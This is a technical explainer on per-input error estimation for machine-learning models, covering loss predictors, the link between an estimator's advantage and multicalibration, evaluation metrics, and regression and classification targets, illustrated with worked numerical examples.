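# Estimating a Model's Error on New Inputs

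## What it means to estimate error on a single input

Error estimation for single inputs is the task of predicting how wrong a trained machine-learning model will be on one input, before anyone knows the right answer. Developers usually report a model's quality as an average, such as a classifier's 90% accuracy on a test set. That average is little help to someone judging a model's output for one X-ray or loan application. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a medical test, where the patient cares much more about how reliable her own result is than about how reliable the test is on average.

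Estimating error on a single input requires a trained base model, which stays fixed, and labelled inputs (inputs paired with their right answers) that played no part in its training. A model's errors on its own training data are usually too small to be typical. A loss measures how wrong each prediction was, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong, or the squared difference between prediction and truth. A developer then fits a second predictor, the error estimator, to those losses by regression. Given a new input, the error estimator outputs an expected loss. Some authors call it a loss predictor, assessor, meta-model or correctness model.

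Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) use about the simplest version of the method in *MetaErr*. They run a fixed image classifier on held-out labelled images, mark each image 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and train a second network to predict the mark from the image. For a base model that outputs a quantity instead of a category, they suggest replacing the mark with the absolute error.

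### One X-ray, with numbers

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. In an example with invented numbers, this base model looks at a new X-ray and outputs a probability p = 0.9 that the patient has pneumonia. The squared loss is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the patient has pneumonia and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if not.

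The hospital can compute an expected loss without a second predictor if it assumes the 0.9 is correct: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. This is the self-estimate, the expected loss implied by the base model's output. For squared loss with two classes, it simplifies to p(1 − p). For right-or-wrong loss, it is one minus the top probability, which is 0.1 here.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 past X-rays that also scored 0.9 and have confirmed diagnoses. Most came from the fixed scanner in the radiology department, and the rest came from a portable bedside machine.

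| Scanner | X-rays | Had pneumonia | Self-estimate | Actual average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 800 | 760 (95%) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Portable | 200 | 140 (70%) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A very simple error estimator looks up the scanner and returns the value in the last column. The new X-ray came from the portable machine, so the estimate is 0.25, nearly three times the self-estimate. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the loss is 0.81, which the estimator misses by 0.56 and the self-estimate by 0.72. If the patient is ill, the loss is 0.01 and the self-estimate is closer. One case can't show which estimate is better overall, so they have to be compared over many. Across all 1,000 X-rays, the mean squared error in predicting the loss is 0.0576 for the self-estimate and 0.0512 for the look-up table. Gollakota and colleagues call this difference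 of 0.0064 the estimator's advantage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same measure to right-or-wrong loss.

In practice, people use more complex models than a two-row table. Gollakota and colleagues fit decision trees, boosted trees, support vector regression and small neural networks to the losses, using the same logic.

The model in the table is calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the patients with a score of 0.9, exactly 90% had pneumonia. But calibration doesn't guarantee that the score is right for each scanner, and here it is too low for one and much too high for the other. Multicalibration requires agreement within many subgroups as well as overall, and the base model doesn't meet that requirement. The estimator's whole advantage comes from this failure. Gollakota and colleagues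 formalize the link in a theorem, which the next section covers.

### What the estimator has to go on

How well an estimator can do depends on the information it receives. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

At minimum, an estimator has the base model's output, p. An estimator with only p can correct a model that is consistently overconfident, but it can do nothing in the X-ray example because all 1,000 scores are the same. An estimator may also have the raw input, which includes the pixels and anything else the base model received. The look-up table is an estimator of this kind if the scanner type came with the image.

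Internal features are numbers that the base model computes while producing its answer, such as the activations of its hidden layers. They add no new information, because anyone with the raw input and a copy of the model can recompute them. They can still help an error estimator, because it is often far smaller than the base model and lacks the computing power to derive them from the raw input.

External features come from outside the base model: a doctor's notes, the patient's history, or an embedding (a list of numbers summarising the input) from another pretrained model. The notes and history can contain facts that can't be recovered from the X-ray. An embedding of the same X-ray adds no facts about the patient, but it brings in what the other model learned from its own training data.

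An estimator can predict error from the input alone, without seeing the model's output. Totakura and Chakraborty's network receives only the image, so once trained it can flag a likely error without running the base model. The assessors in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) likewise use only a task's features to predict whether a language model will succeed at it. This saves substantial compute when the base model takes a lot of it to run.

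### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

The portable machine's average loss of 0.25 has two parts. The first is irreducible noise of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Even a perfect base model, which would output 0.7 for these patients, would have this expected squared loss, because the X-ray does not reveal which of them have pneumonia. The second part is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, which comes from outputting 0.9 instead of 0.7. A better model would avoid it.

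Researchers call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. A person may be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether "kichwa" means head or tail. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but they have no way to learn the result of the toss in advance.

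The line between noise and ignorance is not firm. Noise is "irreducible" only given the inputs at hand. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, and *JUCAL* (2026) also notes that measuring additional features can reduce the noise. For the hospital, a blood test might be such a feature. More data also doesn't always reduce ignorance, as Young (2026) proves with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training input is 0, where the labels are coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit, set once at random. Even a million more labels at input 0 give no information about that bit, but a single label at input 1 reveals it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends dropping the two-way split altogether, because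 researchers have used it to mean too many different things.

An error estimator mostly avoids this disagreement because it predicts the total, so an estimate of 0.25 comes with no breakdown. In *Beyond the Training Data* (2025), a neural network inside a climate model has a second set of outputs that predict its own error. Those outputs detect error both where the weather varies for reasons missing from the inputs and where the training data are sparse. The total is the right number for deciding whether to trust a prediction, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to collect more data. For example, another ten thousand portable X-rays would not reduce the 0.21.

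Young's example is also an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the data an estimator learned from and the data it is used on. A base model that always answers 1 is wrong half the time at input 0 and either always right or always wrong at input 1. Losses at input 0 give no evidence about which, so an error estimator fitted to them cannot determine the error at input 1. Error estimators are themselves trained models, and they can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as base models can. For example, if the hospital buys a third type of scanner, the table will have no row for it.

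### Three common scores

AUROC is the chance that an error estimate ranks a randomly chosen correct case as safer than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. If the hospital treats a score of 0.9 as "pneumonia", the base model is right on 900 of the 1,000 X-rays and wrong on 100. The self-estimate is the same for all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The look-up table ranks X-rays from the fixed scanner as safer, and its AUROC is 0.72.

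The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Giving every X-ray a 90% chance of a correct answer scores 0.090. Giving 95% to X-rays from the fixed scanner and 70% to those from the portable one scores 0.080. The rise from 0.5 to 0.72 and the drop from 0.090 to 0.080 describe the same improvement in different units. The drop looks small because most of the Brier score here comes from noise that no estimator could remove.

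*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models fail, gives an example with two systems. System A answers 66% of questions correctly, and its error estimator has a Brier score of 0.132. System B answers 50% correctly, but its estimator scores 0.029. B may be the safer system to use, since a user can tell in advance which of its answers to accept. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the scale of the Brier score depends on the base model's accuracy, which makes it hard to compare models directly. That effect is too small to explain the gap here, because always predicting each system's average success rate would score 0.224 for A and 0.25 for B.

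Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the standard formula:

ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |share correct in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

To compute ECE, an analyst sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. If 60 predictions have 0.9 confidence and 80% are right, and 40 have 0.6 confidence and 60% are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. For the hospital's 1,000 X-rays, the ECE is zero, although the stated confidence doesn't match the accuracy on either scanner. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, observes that ECE remains widely used despite several papers arguing against it, and suggests that its simplicity may be the reason. ECE is not enough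 to test reliability on a single input. Curves of accuracy against the share of inputs refused come closer to what a user needs, and a later section covers them.

### Tasks that are easy to confuse with this one

Detecting unusual inputs is different from estimating the model's error on them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, separates novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and answer. An unusual X-ray may be easy to read, while an ordinary one may be hard because it shows features common to both sick and healthy patients. A novelty detector needs only the training inputs, not a record of the model's errors, but its output can help estimate error. *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable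 Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) multiplies the probability that an input is familiar by the probability that the model does well on it if it is familiar. This in effect assumes that the model fails on every unfamiliar input, which is cautious but sometimes wrong.

Estimating average accuracy on a whole dataset is also a different problem, and Totakura and Chakraborty consider it easier. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average, so the self-estimate of 0.09 is exactly right for the 1,000 X-rays together, although it is wrong for each scanner.

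Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, distinguish assessors from verifiers by timing. An assessor predicts the outcome in advance, and a verifier checks it afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues enforce this in their benchmark by barring estimators from using the language model's answer, partly to save computation on questions the model would get wrong and partly because a persuasive wrong answer could fool the estimator. They do allow the model's internal activations on the question. Other researchers are less strict, and an estimator that takes p as a feature already depends on the output. It is more useful to distinguish verification from error estimation by the evidence each uses. Verification involves examining the answer itself, such as working through a proof line by line to find the mistake, while error estimation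 predicts a mistake from the model's record on similar problems.

### Where the idea came from

Hendrickx and colleagues trace the reject option to papers by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Chow's rule was to refuse an input whenever the probability of the most likely class fell below a threshold, which was set by how bad an error is compared with a refusal. The rule uses the model's estimate of its own error, so it depends on the model's probabilities being accurate.

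A second line of work came from active learning, where a developer with a limited budget picks which examples to pay people to label. The classic method was to pick the input the model was least certain about. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, instead predicted the loss directly. They attached a small module to several hidden layers of a neural network, trained the module and the network together, and in each round sent the 1,000 images with the highest predicted loss to human annotators. Gollakota and colleagues know of no earlier study of explicit loss prediction. Rajendran and LeVine's paper, from the same year, aims to estimate for any classifier the probability that its error on an input stays below a tolerance the user chooses.

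Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed introduced the word "assessor" in *Training on the Test Set* (2022). They objected that AI evaluation reduces detailed test results to a few averages, and proposed training an assessor model on the detailed results to predict how a given system will do on a given problem. They also proposed giving every deployed AI system its own assessor. Much of the later work on language models takes this approach. Loss predictors are also still used in active learning. In *Explore Where It Matters* (2026), a rover learning to drive on new ground uses one to find the manoeuvres where its model of its own motion is likely to be wrong in ways that affect the task, and gathers its next data on those manoeuvres.

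## Deciding whether a separate estimator can beat the model's own estimate

A base model that outputs probabilities already provides an estimate of its own error, so a developer needs some reason to expect a second predictor to do better. For two-class problems, Gollakota and colleagues proved that a separate error estimator can beat this self-estimate only if the base model's probabilities are wrong on some set of inputs that the estimator can identify. Conversely, anyone who can identify such a set can build an estimator with an advantage, though the advantage may be smaller than the error in the probabilities. An advantage is therefore evidence of a flaw in the base model, often one that developers could repair. In regression, however, an estimator can be useful even when the base model's predictions have no flaw.

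### A model that is right on average

Suppose a lender's model outputs a 0.8 probability of repayment for every applicant. Half are salaried, and 95% of them repay, while the other half are self-employed, and 65% repay. The overall rate is 80%, so the model is calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of calibration research, point out that a predictor can always achieve perfect calibration by outputting the average for everyone.

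The squared loss is 0.04 when an applicant repays and 0.64 when one defaults.

| Applicants | True repayment rate | Self-estimate | True expected loss | Expected loss after correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.0475 |
| Self-employed | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.1375 |

An error estimator that outputs 0.07 for salaried applicants and 0.25 for self-employed ones is right about both groups. The model's own estimate is off by 0.09 for each group, so the estimator's advantage in squared error is 0.09² = 0.0081.

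The lender could also correct the model so that it outputs 0.95 and 0.65. This cuts the mean squared loss from 0.16 to 0.1375. It also makes the self-estimate correct, since 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. After the correction, knowing the employment type no longer helps a separate estimator beat the self-estimate.

### Why the self-estimate goes wrong

The theorem applies to proper losses. A loss is proper if a model minimises its expected loss by outputting the true probability. Squared loss and cross-entropy are both proper, but absolute error is not. If 70% of applicants repay, the expected absolute error of an output p is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, so a model minimises it by outputting 1 instead of the true probability, 0.7.

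Every proper loss satisfies an identity:

loss = H(p) + (y − p) × H′(p)

Here y is the label, 0 or 1, H(p) is the self-estimate, and H′(p) is the slope of H. Since y takes only two values, the loss at a fixed p is a straight line in y. The slope of that line is the loss when y = 1 minus the loss when y = 0. Its height at y = p is the average of those two losses with weights p and 1 − p, which is the self-estimate. The identity requires properness only to make the line's slope equal H′(p).

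For squared loss, H(p) = p(1 − p) and H′(p) = 1 − 2p. At p = 0.8 these are 0.16 and −0.6. The identity gives 0.16 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.04 for an applicant who repays and 0.16 + (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 0.64 for one who defaults, which match the squared errors (1 − 0.8)² and (0 − 0.8)².

Now write p\* for the true probability given the information available about an input. Averaging the identity over the label gives:

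expected loss − self-estimate = (p\* − p) × H′(p)

For salaried applicants this is 0.15 × (−0.6) = −0.09. The equation shows that the self-estimate is wrong on average only where p is wrong. No amount of noise causes this error, because a correct p already accounts for the noise.

### The theorem

Multicalibration error needs a precise definition here. Take a collection C of weight functions. Each function c gives every input a weight between −1 and 1, and it may depend on anything the estimator receives. Then:

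MCE(C) = the largest value of |E[(y − p) × c]| over all c in C

E stands for the average over inputs and labels. If c is 1 for salaried applicants and 0 for everyone else, the average is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which is the group's share of the population times the model's error on that group. Gollakota and colleagues use the term "witness to the violation" for a weight function that makes this average large.

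Let F be the family of error estimators that a developer is willing to consider, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The theorem in Gollakota and colleagues is:

½ × (best advantage in F) ≤ MCE(C) ≤ √(best advantage in F′)

For each estimator f in F, the collection C contains the weight function c = (f − H(p)) × H′(p). The family F′ is slightly larger than F because it also contains the mixtures (1 − β)H(p) + βf, where β lies between −1 and 1 and any result outside the range 0 to 1 is moved to the nearer end. The theorem assumes that losses and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so applying it to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, takes extra care.

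In the lending example, if F contains only the estimator that outputs 0.07 and 0.25, its weight function is (−0.09) × (−0.6) = 0.054 for salaried applicants and −0.054 for self-employed ones. The multicalibration error is 0.15 × 0.054 = 0.0081, and the theorem gives 0.00405 ≤ 0.0081 ≤ 0.09.

Both proofs are short. Write r for the self-estimate's mistake, loss − H(p), and δ for the estimator's departure from the self-estimate, f − H(p). The estimator's own mistake is r − δ, so its advantage is:

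E[r²] − E[(r − δ)²] = 2E[rδ] − E[δ²]

The last term of the advantage subtracts a square, which is never negative, so the advantage is at most 2E[rδ]. By the identity, r = (y − p) × H′(p), so E[rδ] = E[(y − p) × δH′(p)]. Here δH′(p) is this estimator's weight function c, so the violation is at least half the advantage. An estimator can therefore improve on the self-estimate only if its departures from it, multiplied by the self-estimate's mistakes, are positive on average. Those mistakes are the model's label errors multiplied by a known number.

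A violation also implies an advantage. Suppose some estimator's weight function shows a violation of size β, so that E[rδ] = β. (If the average is negative, we reverse the sign of δ.) We build a new estimator, H(p) + βδ, which adds only part of δ to H(p). Replacing δ with βδ in the formula above gives an advantage of 2β² − β²E[δ²]. Since δ lies between −1 and 1, E[δ²] is at most 1, and the advantage is at least β². If an estimate falls outside the range 0 to 1, moving it back into that range brings it closer to the loss, which lies in the same range, so this step cannot reduce the advantage. F′ therefore contains an estimator with an advantage of at least β², and taking the square root gives the upper bound.

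Gollakota and colleagues conclude that finding a useful error estimator is no easier than auditing the base model for multicalibration, and not much harder. But there is still a real gap between the two bounds. A multicalibration violation of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001, which could be hard to detect in a modest test set.

The result also depends on F. A model might pass every check that a shallow decision tree can express but fail one that a neural network can express. The theorem describes averages over the whole population, so it doesn't account for overfitting. An estimator fitted to a few dozen losses can easily do worse than the self-estimate.

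### From an advantage to a repair

The equation for the expected loss can also be run backwards. Solving it for the true probability gives:

p\* = p + (expected loss − H(p)) / H′(p)

With the estimates from the lending example, this is 0.8 + (−0.09)/(−0.6) = 0.95 for salaried applicants and 0.8 + 0.09/(−0.6) = 0.65 for self-employed ones. The corrected predictions can therefore be computed from the base model's predictions and the error estimates. Real estimates are noisier than these, but Gollakota and colleagues note that a witness is enough to improve the base model even when it doesn't give the exact correction. The argument is the same as in the second proof, with the label in place of the loss. Moving p a little in the direction of c reduces its squared loss.

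The same algebra gives the largest advantage any estimator could have, the average of (p\* − p)² × H′(p)². For squared loss, the second factor is (1 − 2p)², which is never more than 1, so the advantage can't exceed the average of (p\* − p)². That average is the part of the base model's loss that a better model would avoid. In the lending example, the avoidable part is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the advantage is 0.36 times that.

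An estimate of total loss does not separate avoidable loss from unavoidable loss, but an advantage that holds up on new data is a lower bound on the avoidable part. If the lender measures an advantage of 0.0081 on new data, at least 0.0081 of the model's squared loss is avoidable.

### The blind spot at 0.5

Failing to find an advantage is much weaker evidence. Suppose the lender's model outputs 0.5 for everyone, but every salaried applicant repays and every self-employed one defaults. The output gives no information about who will repay. Yet the model's squared loss is 0.25 on each applicant, whether or not they repay, and its self-estimate is also 0.25, so no error estimator can improve on it.

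Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot. It occurs where H′(p) = 0, meaning the loss is the same for both labels. For squared loss, the effect extends to nearby outputs. If a model is off by 0.2, the best possible advantage is 0.04 × 0.64 = 0.0256 at p = 0.9 and 0.0016, a sixteenth as much, at p = 0.6.

They suggest avoiding the problem by repeating the exercise with several proper losses that have different blind spots. Such losses are easy to make, for example by adding 0.4 to the squared loss whenever an applicant defaults. The loss stays proper because the added amount doesn't depend on the model's output, but the losses for default and repayment are now equal at p = 0.3 instead of p = 0.5. At p = 0.5 they are 0.65 and 0.25, so an estimator can gain by telling the two groups apart.

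Right-or-wrong loss has no blind spot at 0.5, since an answer is always either right or wrong. In the original lending example, the model outputs 0.8 and so predicts that everyone will repay. Its self-estimate is a 20% chance of error, but the true chances are 5% and 35%, so the best advantage is the full 0.0225. Correcting the model's confidence helps less here than it did for squared loss, because the corrected outputs of 0.95 and 0.65 both still mean "will repay" and accuracy stays at 80%.

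### What happens with real models

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two public tables of bank customers, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained base models from six families: naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. For each base model, they trained four kinds of error estimator, from a single decision tree to a neural network, to predict the squared loss. Each estimator received the customer's features and the base model's output.

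To measure multicalibration error, they defined 13 groups of customers in the Credit Default data and 15 in Bank Marketing, using combinations of features such as occupation, education and gender. They computed a smoothed version of expected calibration error in each group and took the highest value. The estimators had larger advantages when the base model's worst-group error was higher, and this held across the different kinds of estimator.

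They also examined each group separately, this time using only the neural-network estimator. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated overall, the estimator had a larger advantage in groups where calibration was worse. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible in every group. The decision-tree result is slightly surprising because Gollakota and colleagues had listed decision trees among the models that tend to be well calibrated without adjustment.

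These are correlations on two datasets, and the worst error among a few hand-picked groups is not the quantity in the theorem. The negligible advantages are probably the more useful result for a practitioner. An estimator that receives the same columns as a competently trained classifier for a small table may barely improve on the classifier's self-estimate. This is easy to test, however, by fitting an off-the-shelf regression to the losses and comparing it with the self-estimate on new data.

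Image classifiers left more room for a separate estimator to beat the model's own estimate. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot trained a standard image network on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to fit a small network that predicted the image network's right-or-wrong loss. They refitted the small network after every pass through the data and plotted how much its advantage over the image network's own estimate had changed since the first pass. The advantage hardly changed on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. It grew a great deal on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and even more on StanfordCars, where the task is to tell 196 car models apart.

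Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number to correct overall overconfidence, did not remove the growth. That fits the theorem, because one number for all inputs can't correct errors that go in different directions for different groups. Averaging five separately trained networks kept the advantage close to its starting value on all three datasets. A flat curve is not enough to conclude that the classifier's confidence is about as good as it can be, though Rabanser and Papernot take it as a sign of this. The curves show how much the advantage has changed since the first pass, not its size, and a stronger estimator might find errors that a small network misses.

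Some networks have a built-in loss-prediction head, a second output that estimates the loss of the main one. The theorem also implies that when a two-class model with such a head finishes training, either the head adds little to the model's self-estimate, or the main output has errors that the head could help correct. Gollakota and colleagues consider it ideal for the head to end up with no advantage, although it may have improved the main output during training.

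### Facts the base model never received

The true probability p\* depends on what information is available. In the lending example, suppose the base model never received the applicants' employment type and nothing in its inputs is related to it. Given those inputs, 0.8 is the best possible output for everyone. Neither a larger model nor a larger error estimator restricted to the same inputs would improve on it. But an estimator that receives the employment type can get the full advantage of 0.0081 with a two-row table.

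The model's internal features save the estimator computation but give it no information beyond the model's own inputs. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a model can be multicalibrated for very complex functions of those inputs and still be miscalibrated for a simple function of inputs it doesn't receive. For example, an X-ray model might pass every calibration check based on the image but be miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history.

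External information doesn't always add much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tested whether physicians' judgments improve predictions for patients whom an algorithm can't tell apart. On 724 patients held out for testing, the mean squared error was 0.1442 without the physicians' judgments and 0.1362 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did find signs that the judgments may help if used only for some patients. They were predicting patients' outcomes, not a model's loss, but by the theorem the two tasks depend on the same information. A hospital with doctors' notes therefore has a good reason to try an error estimator, though it may not work.

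### Regression: foreseeable errors without a flaw

All of this relies on the label having two possible values. If an applicant's chance of repaying is 0.95, the variance of the outcome is 0.95 × 0.05, so a model with the right mean also has the right variance. For continuous outcomes, the mean doesn't determine the variance.

Suppose a hospital model predicts how many days patients will stay. Two equally large groups both stay five days on average, but the standard deviation is one day in the first group and four days in the second. Under squared loss, the best possible prediction is five days for everyone, with an expected squared error of 1 in the first group and 16 in the second. An error estimator that can tell the groups apart will output 1 and 16, which helps anyone planning beds even though the prediction itself can't be improved.

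A model that outputs only a mean gives no estimate of its own error, so the natural baseline is its average squared error, here 8.5. This baseline is off by 7.5 for every patient, so the estimator's advantage over it is 7.5² = 56.25. The estimator has this advantage even though the model's predictions are perfect, whereas in the two-class setting an advantage would have been evidence that the predictions were wrong.

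Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, construct data in which one input controls the mean and another controls the noise:

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A perfect model outputs a·x₁ and has no use for x₂. Its expected squared error is b²x₂⁴, which depends on x₂ alone. They also explain why classifiers are less exposed to this problem. A smooth classifier's output has to pass through 0.5 on the way from one class to the other, so its confidence must drop near the boundary. A smooth prediction of the mean places no such limit on the noise.

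The estimator needs the right inputs to use this. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) argues that an estimator without the raw input can at best learn one variance for all inputs. That is true for the hospital, where the base model always predicts five, but it is a little too strong if the estimator receives the base model's prediction and the noise grows with that prediction, as it might for house prices.

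Some regression models output a variance along with the mean, as an estimate of their own error. If a separate estimator beats that estimate, the predicted mean or variance is wrong. But checking a variance is harder than checking a mean. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, give an example with two equally common inputs, where the outcome is always 1 at one input and always 2 at the other. The true variance is 0 at each input. If an auditor pools all inputs with a predicted variance of 0, the outcomes are 1 and 2, which have a variance of ¼, so the correct predictions fail the check. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) had already identified this problem. If the model also outputs the mean, the auditor can avoid the problem by pooling only inputs with the same predicted mean and variance.

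Learning a mean and a mean absolute deviation that are multicalibrated together takes more data than learning a multicalibrated mean alone. Lu and colleagues prove that halving the permitted error for the pair takes about 16 times as many examples in the worst case. For a mean alone, it takes about 8 times as many. An error estimator for a fixed base model avoids the pooling problem because it predicts squared distances from predictions that don't change, and those distances can be averaged.

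### "Then just fix the model"

If a separate estimator's advantage reveals a flaw in the model, then for two-class problems there is a good reason to correct the model instead of adding the estimator. The corrected lending model has a lower loss and estimates its own error accurately, whereas the error estimator doesn't change the model's loss on any input.

A repair can also serve more people, because an estimator fitted to squared loss is of limited use to someone with different losses. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being without one in the rain. That person should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone deciding whether to hold a party outdoors has different losses but can use the same forecast. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a developer can train one model whose self-estimates nearly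 match the best estimator in a chosen family for every proper loss in a broad class. This class includes the infinitely many proper losses that change no faster than the model's output does.

The objection assumes that whoever finds the flaw can retrain the model. Often one organisation trains a model and many others use it, sometimes without being told what data it was trained on. Jordahn and colleagues worked with two chemistry models, UMA and AllScAIP, whose developers had trained them on 100 million molecules or more. Retraining the models to output a variance was not feasible, so the researchers fitted simple variance estimators to the models' internal features, using about 10,000 held-out molecules each time. They left the models themselves fixed, so the energy predictions did not change.

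They scored the estimated variances by negative log-likelihood, which penalises variances that are too large or too small, so lower is better. Using one variance for all molecules scored 0.290 for UMA and −0.354 for AllScAIP. Averaging the estimators from different layers improved these scores to −1.36 and −1.94. But a single estimator that used all of UMA's layers at once scored 2.07, much worse than the constant variance.

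Still, a user who can't retrain a model may be able to correct its output. If the lender bought its model from a vendor, it can put the 0.8 and the error estimate into the formula for p\* and use the result, 0.95 or 0.65, instead of 0.8. When there are only two classes and the user can adjust the probability, the objection mostly succeeds, because the user can turn an error estimator with an advantage into a better probability and has little reason not to.

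With more than two classes, an error estimate no longer determines the correction. Suppose a classifier picks one of 100 bird species with 90% confidence, and the error estimator puts the chance of a mistake at 60%. The user can lower the confidence to 40% but still doesn't know which of the other 99 species to choose. Error estimates have the same limitation for a model that outlines objects in images, and Gollakota and colleagues note that such a model may not have a self-estimate. Knowing that an outline is probably bad doesn't produce a better one, though it is enough to justify sending the image to a person.

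## Choosing which error to predict and collecting examples of it

An error estimator's target is the loss it learns to predict. The natural target is the loss that the decision depends on. A bank choosing which applications a person should check needs to know whether the model is likely to be right or wrong, while a hospital planning its beds needs to know how many days off the model is likely to be. But that loss is sometimes hard to learn to predict, and sometimes the best response to a predictable error is to correct it.

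### Right, wrong and nearly right

For a classifier, the simplest target is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. An estimator trained on these targets with squared loss or cross-entropy outputs a probability of error, which is easy to act on. But the targets carry little information, because a correct prediction gets 0 whether the model barely favored the right class or was nearly certain of it.

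*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed a finer target, the probability that the model gave to the true class. Suppose an image model with ten classes outputs 0.45 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and a total of 0.15 for the other eight. If the animal is a cat, the model is right and the target is 0.45; if it is a dog, the model is wrong and the target is 0.40. Either value indicates that the image is hard for the model. The true class of a new image is unknown, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to predict the target.

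If the true class probability is above 1/2, the model must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the model must be wrong, because at least one class always gets 1/K or more. Between those values, the model can be right or wrong.

Corbière and colleagues compared true class probability with right-or-wrong marks as training targets by measuring how well each version of ConfidNet ranked errors ahead of correct predictions. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. True class probability scored slightly higher, with 49.9% against 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% against 49.0% on CamVid, where the model labels every pixel of a road scene. They suspect that the finer target helps most when the classifier makes few errors.

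The guarantees apply to the true class probability itself, not to an estimate of it. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to its top class on a set of blurry images but is right on only 60% of them. The average true class probability is then between 0.57 and 0.59, so a perfect estimator would output a number above 1/2 for these images even though the model gets 40% of them wrong. A developer who needs the probability of an error should predict directly whether the model is right or wrong, or check on held-out data how often the model errs at each predicted value.

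### Signed errors should be subtracted

A regression model's error has a direction as well as a size. The table shows a model's errors in predicting the solubility of two invented kinds of compound. Each error is the prediction minus the measurement.

| Compounds | Errors | Average signed error | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
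| Acids | Always +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Salts | +0.5 or −0.5, equally often | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An estimator of absolute or squared error outputs the same value for both kinds. An estimator of signed error outputs +0.5 for acids, and the chemist should subtract that from the model's prediction instead of reporting it as an uncertainty. The correction creates a new base model, so the developer has to recompute the losses before training an estimator of the remaining error.

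For salts, there is no predictable signed error to subtract. Their errors may be pure measurement noise, in which case the predictable absolute error isn't evidence of a flaw, just as it wasn't for the hospital stays. The errors might also depend on something the estimator doesn't receive, such as the temperature of the laboratory. Adding that as a feature could make some of the signed error predictable.

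Heid, McGill and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry*, divide chemical prediction error into noise in the data, model bias and model variance (the disagreement between retrained copies of a model). They found that each can be significant in different settings and needs its own treatment. Averaging several copies reduces the variance but not the noise or bias.

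UNIQUE is a Python library for comparing uncertainty estimates in drug discovery. Its documentation page *Error Models* describes estimators for all three regression targets: the absolute error, the squared error and the plain difference between measurement and prediction. Users can choose LASSO, a linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The estimator's inputs always include the base model's prediction and a set of uncertainty measures, and one of the three input settings adds the original description of the molecule.

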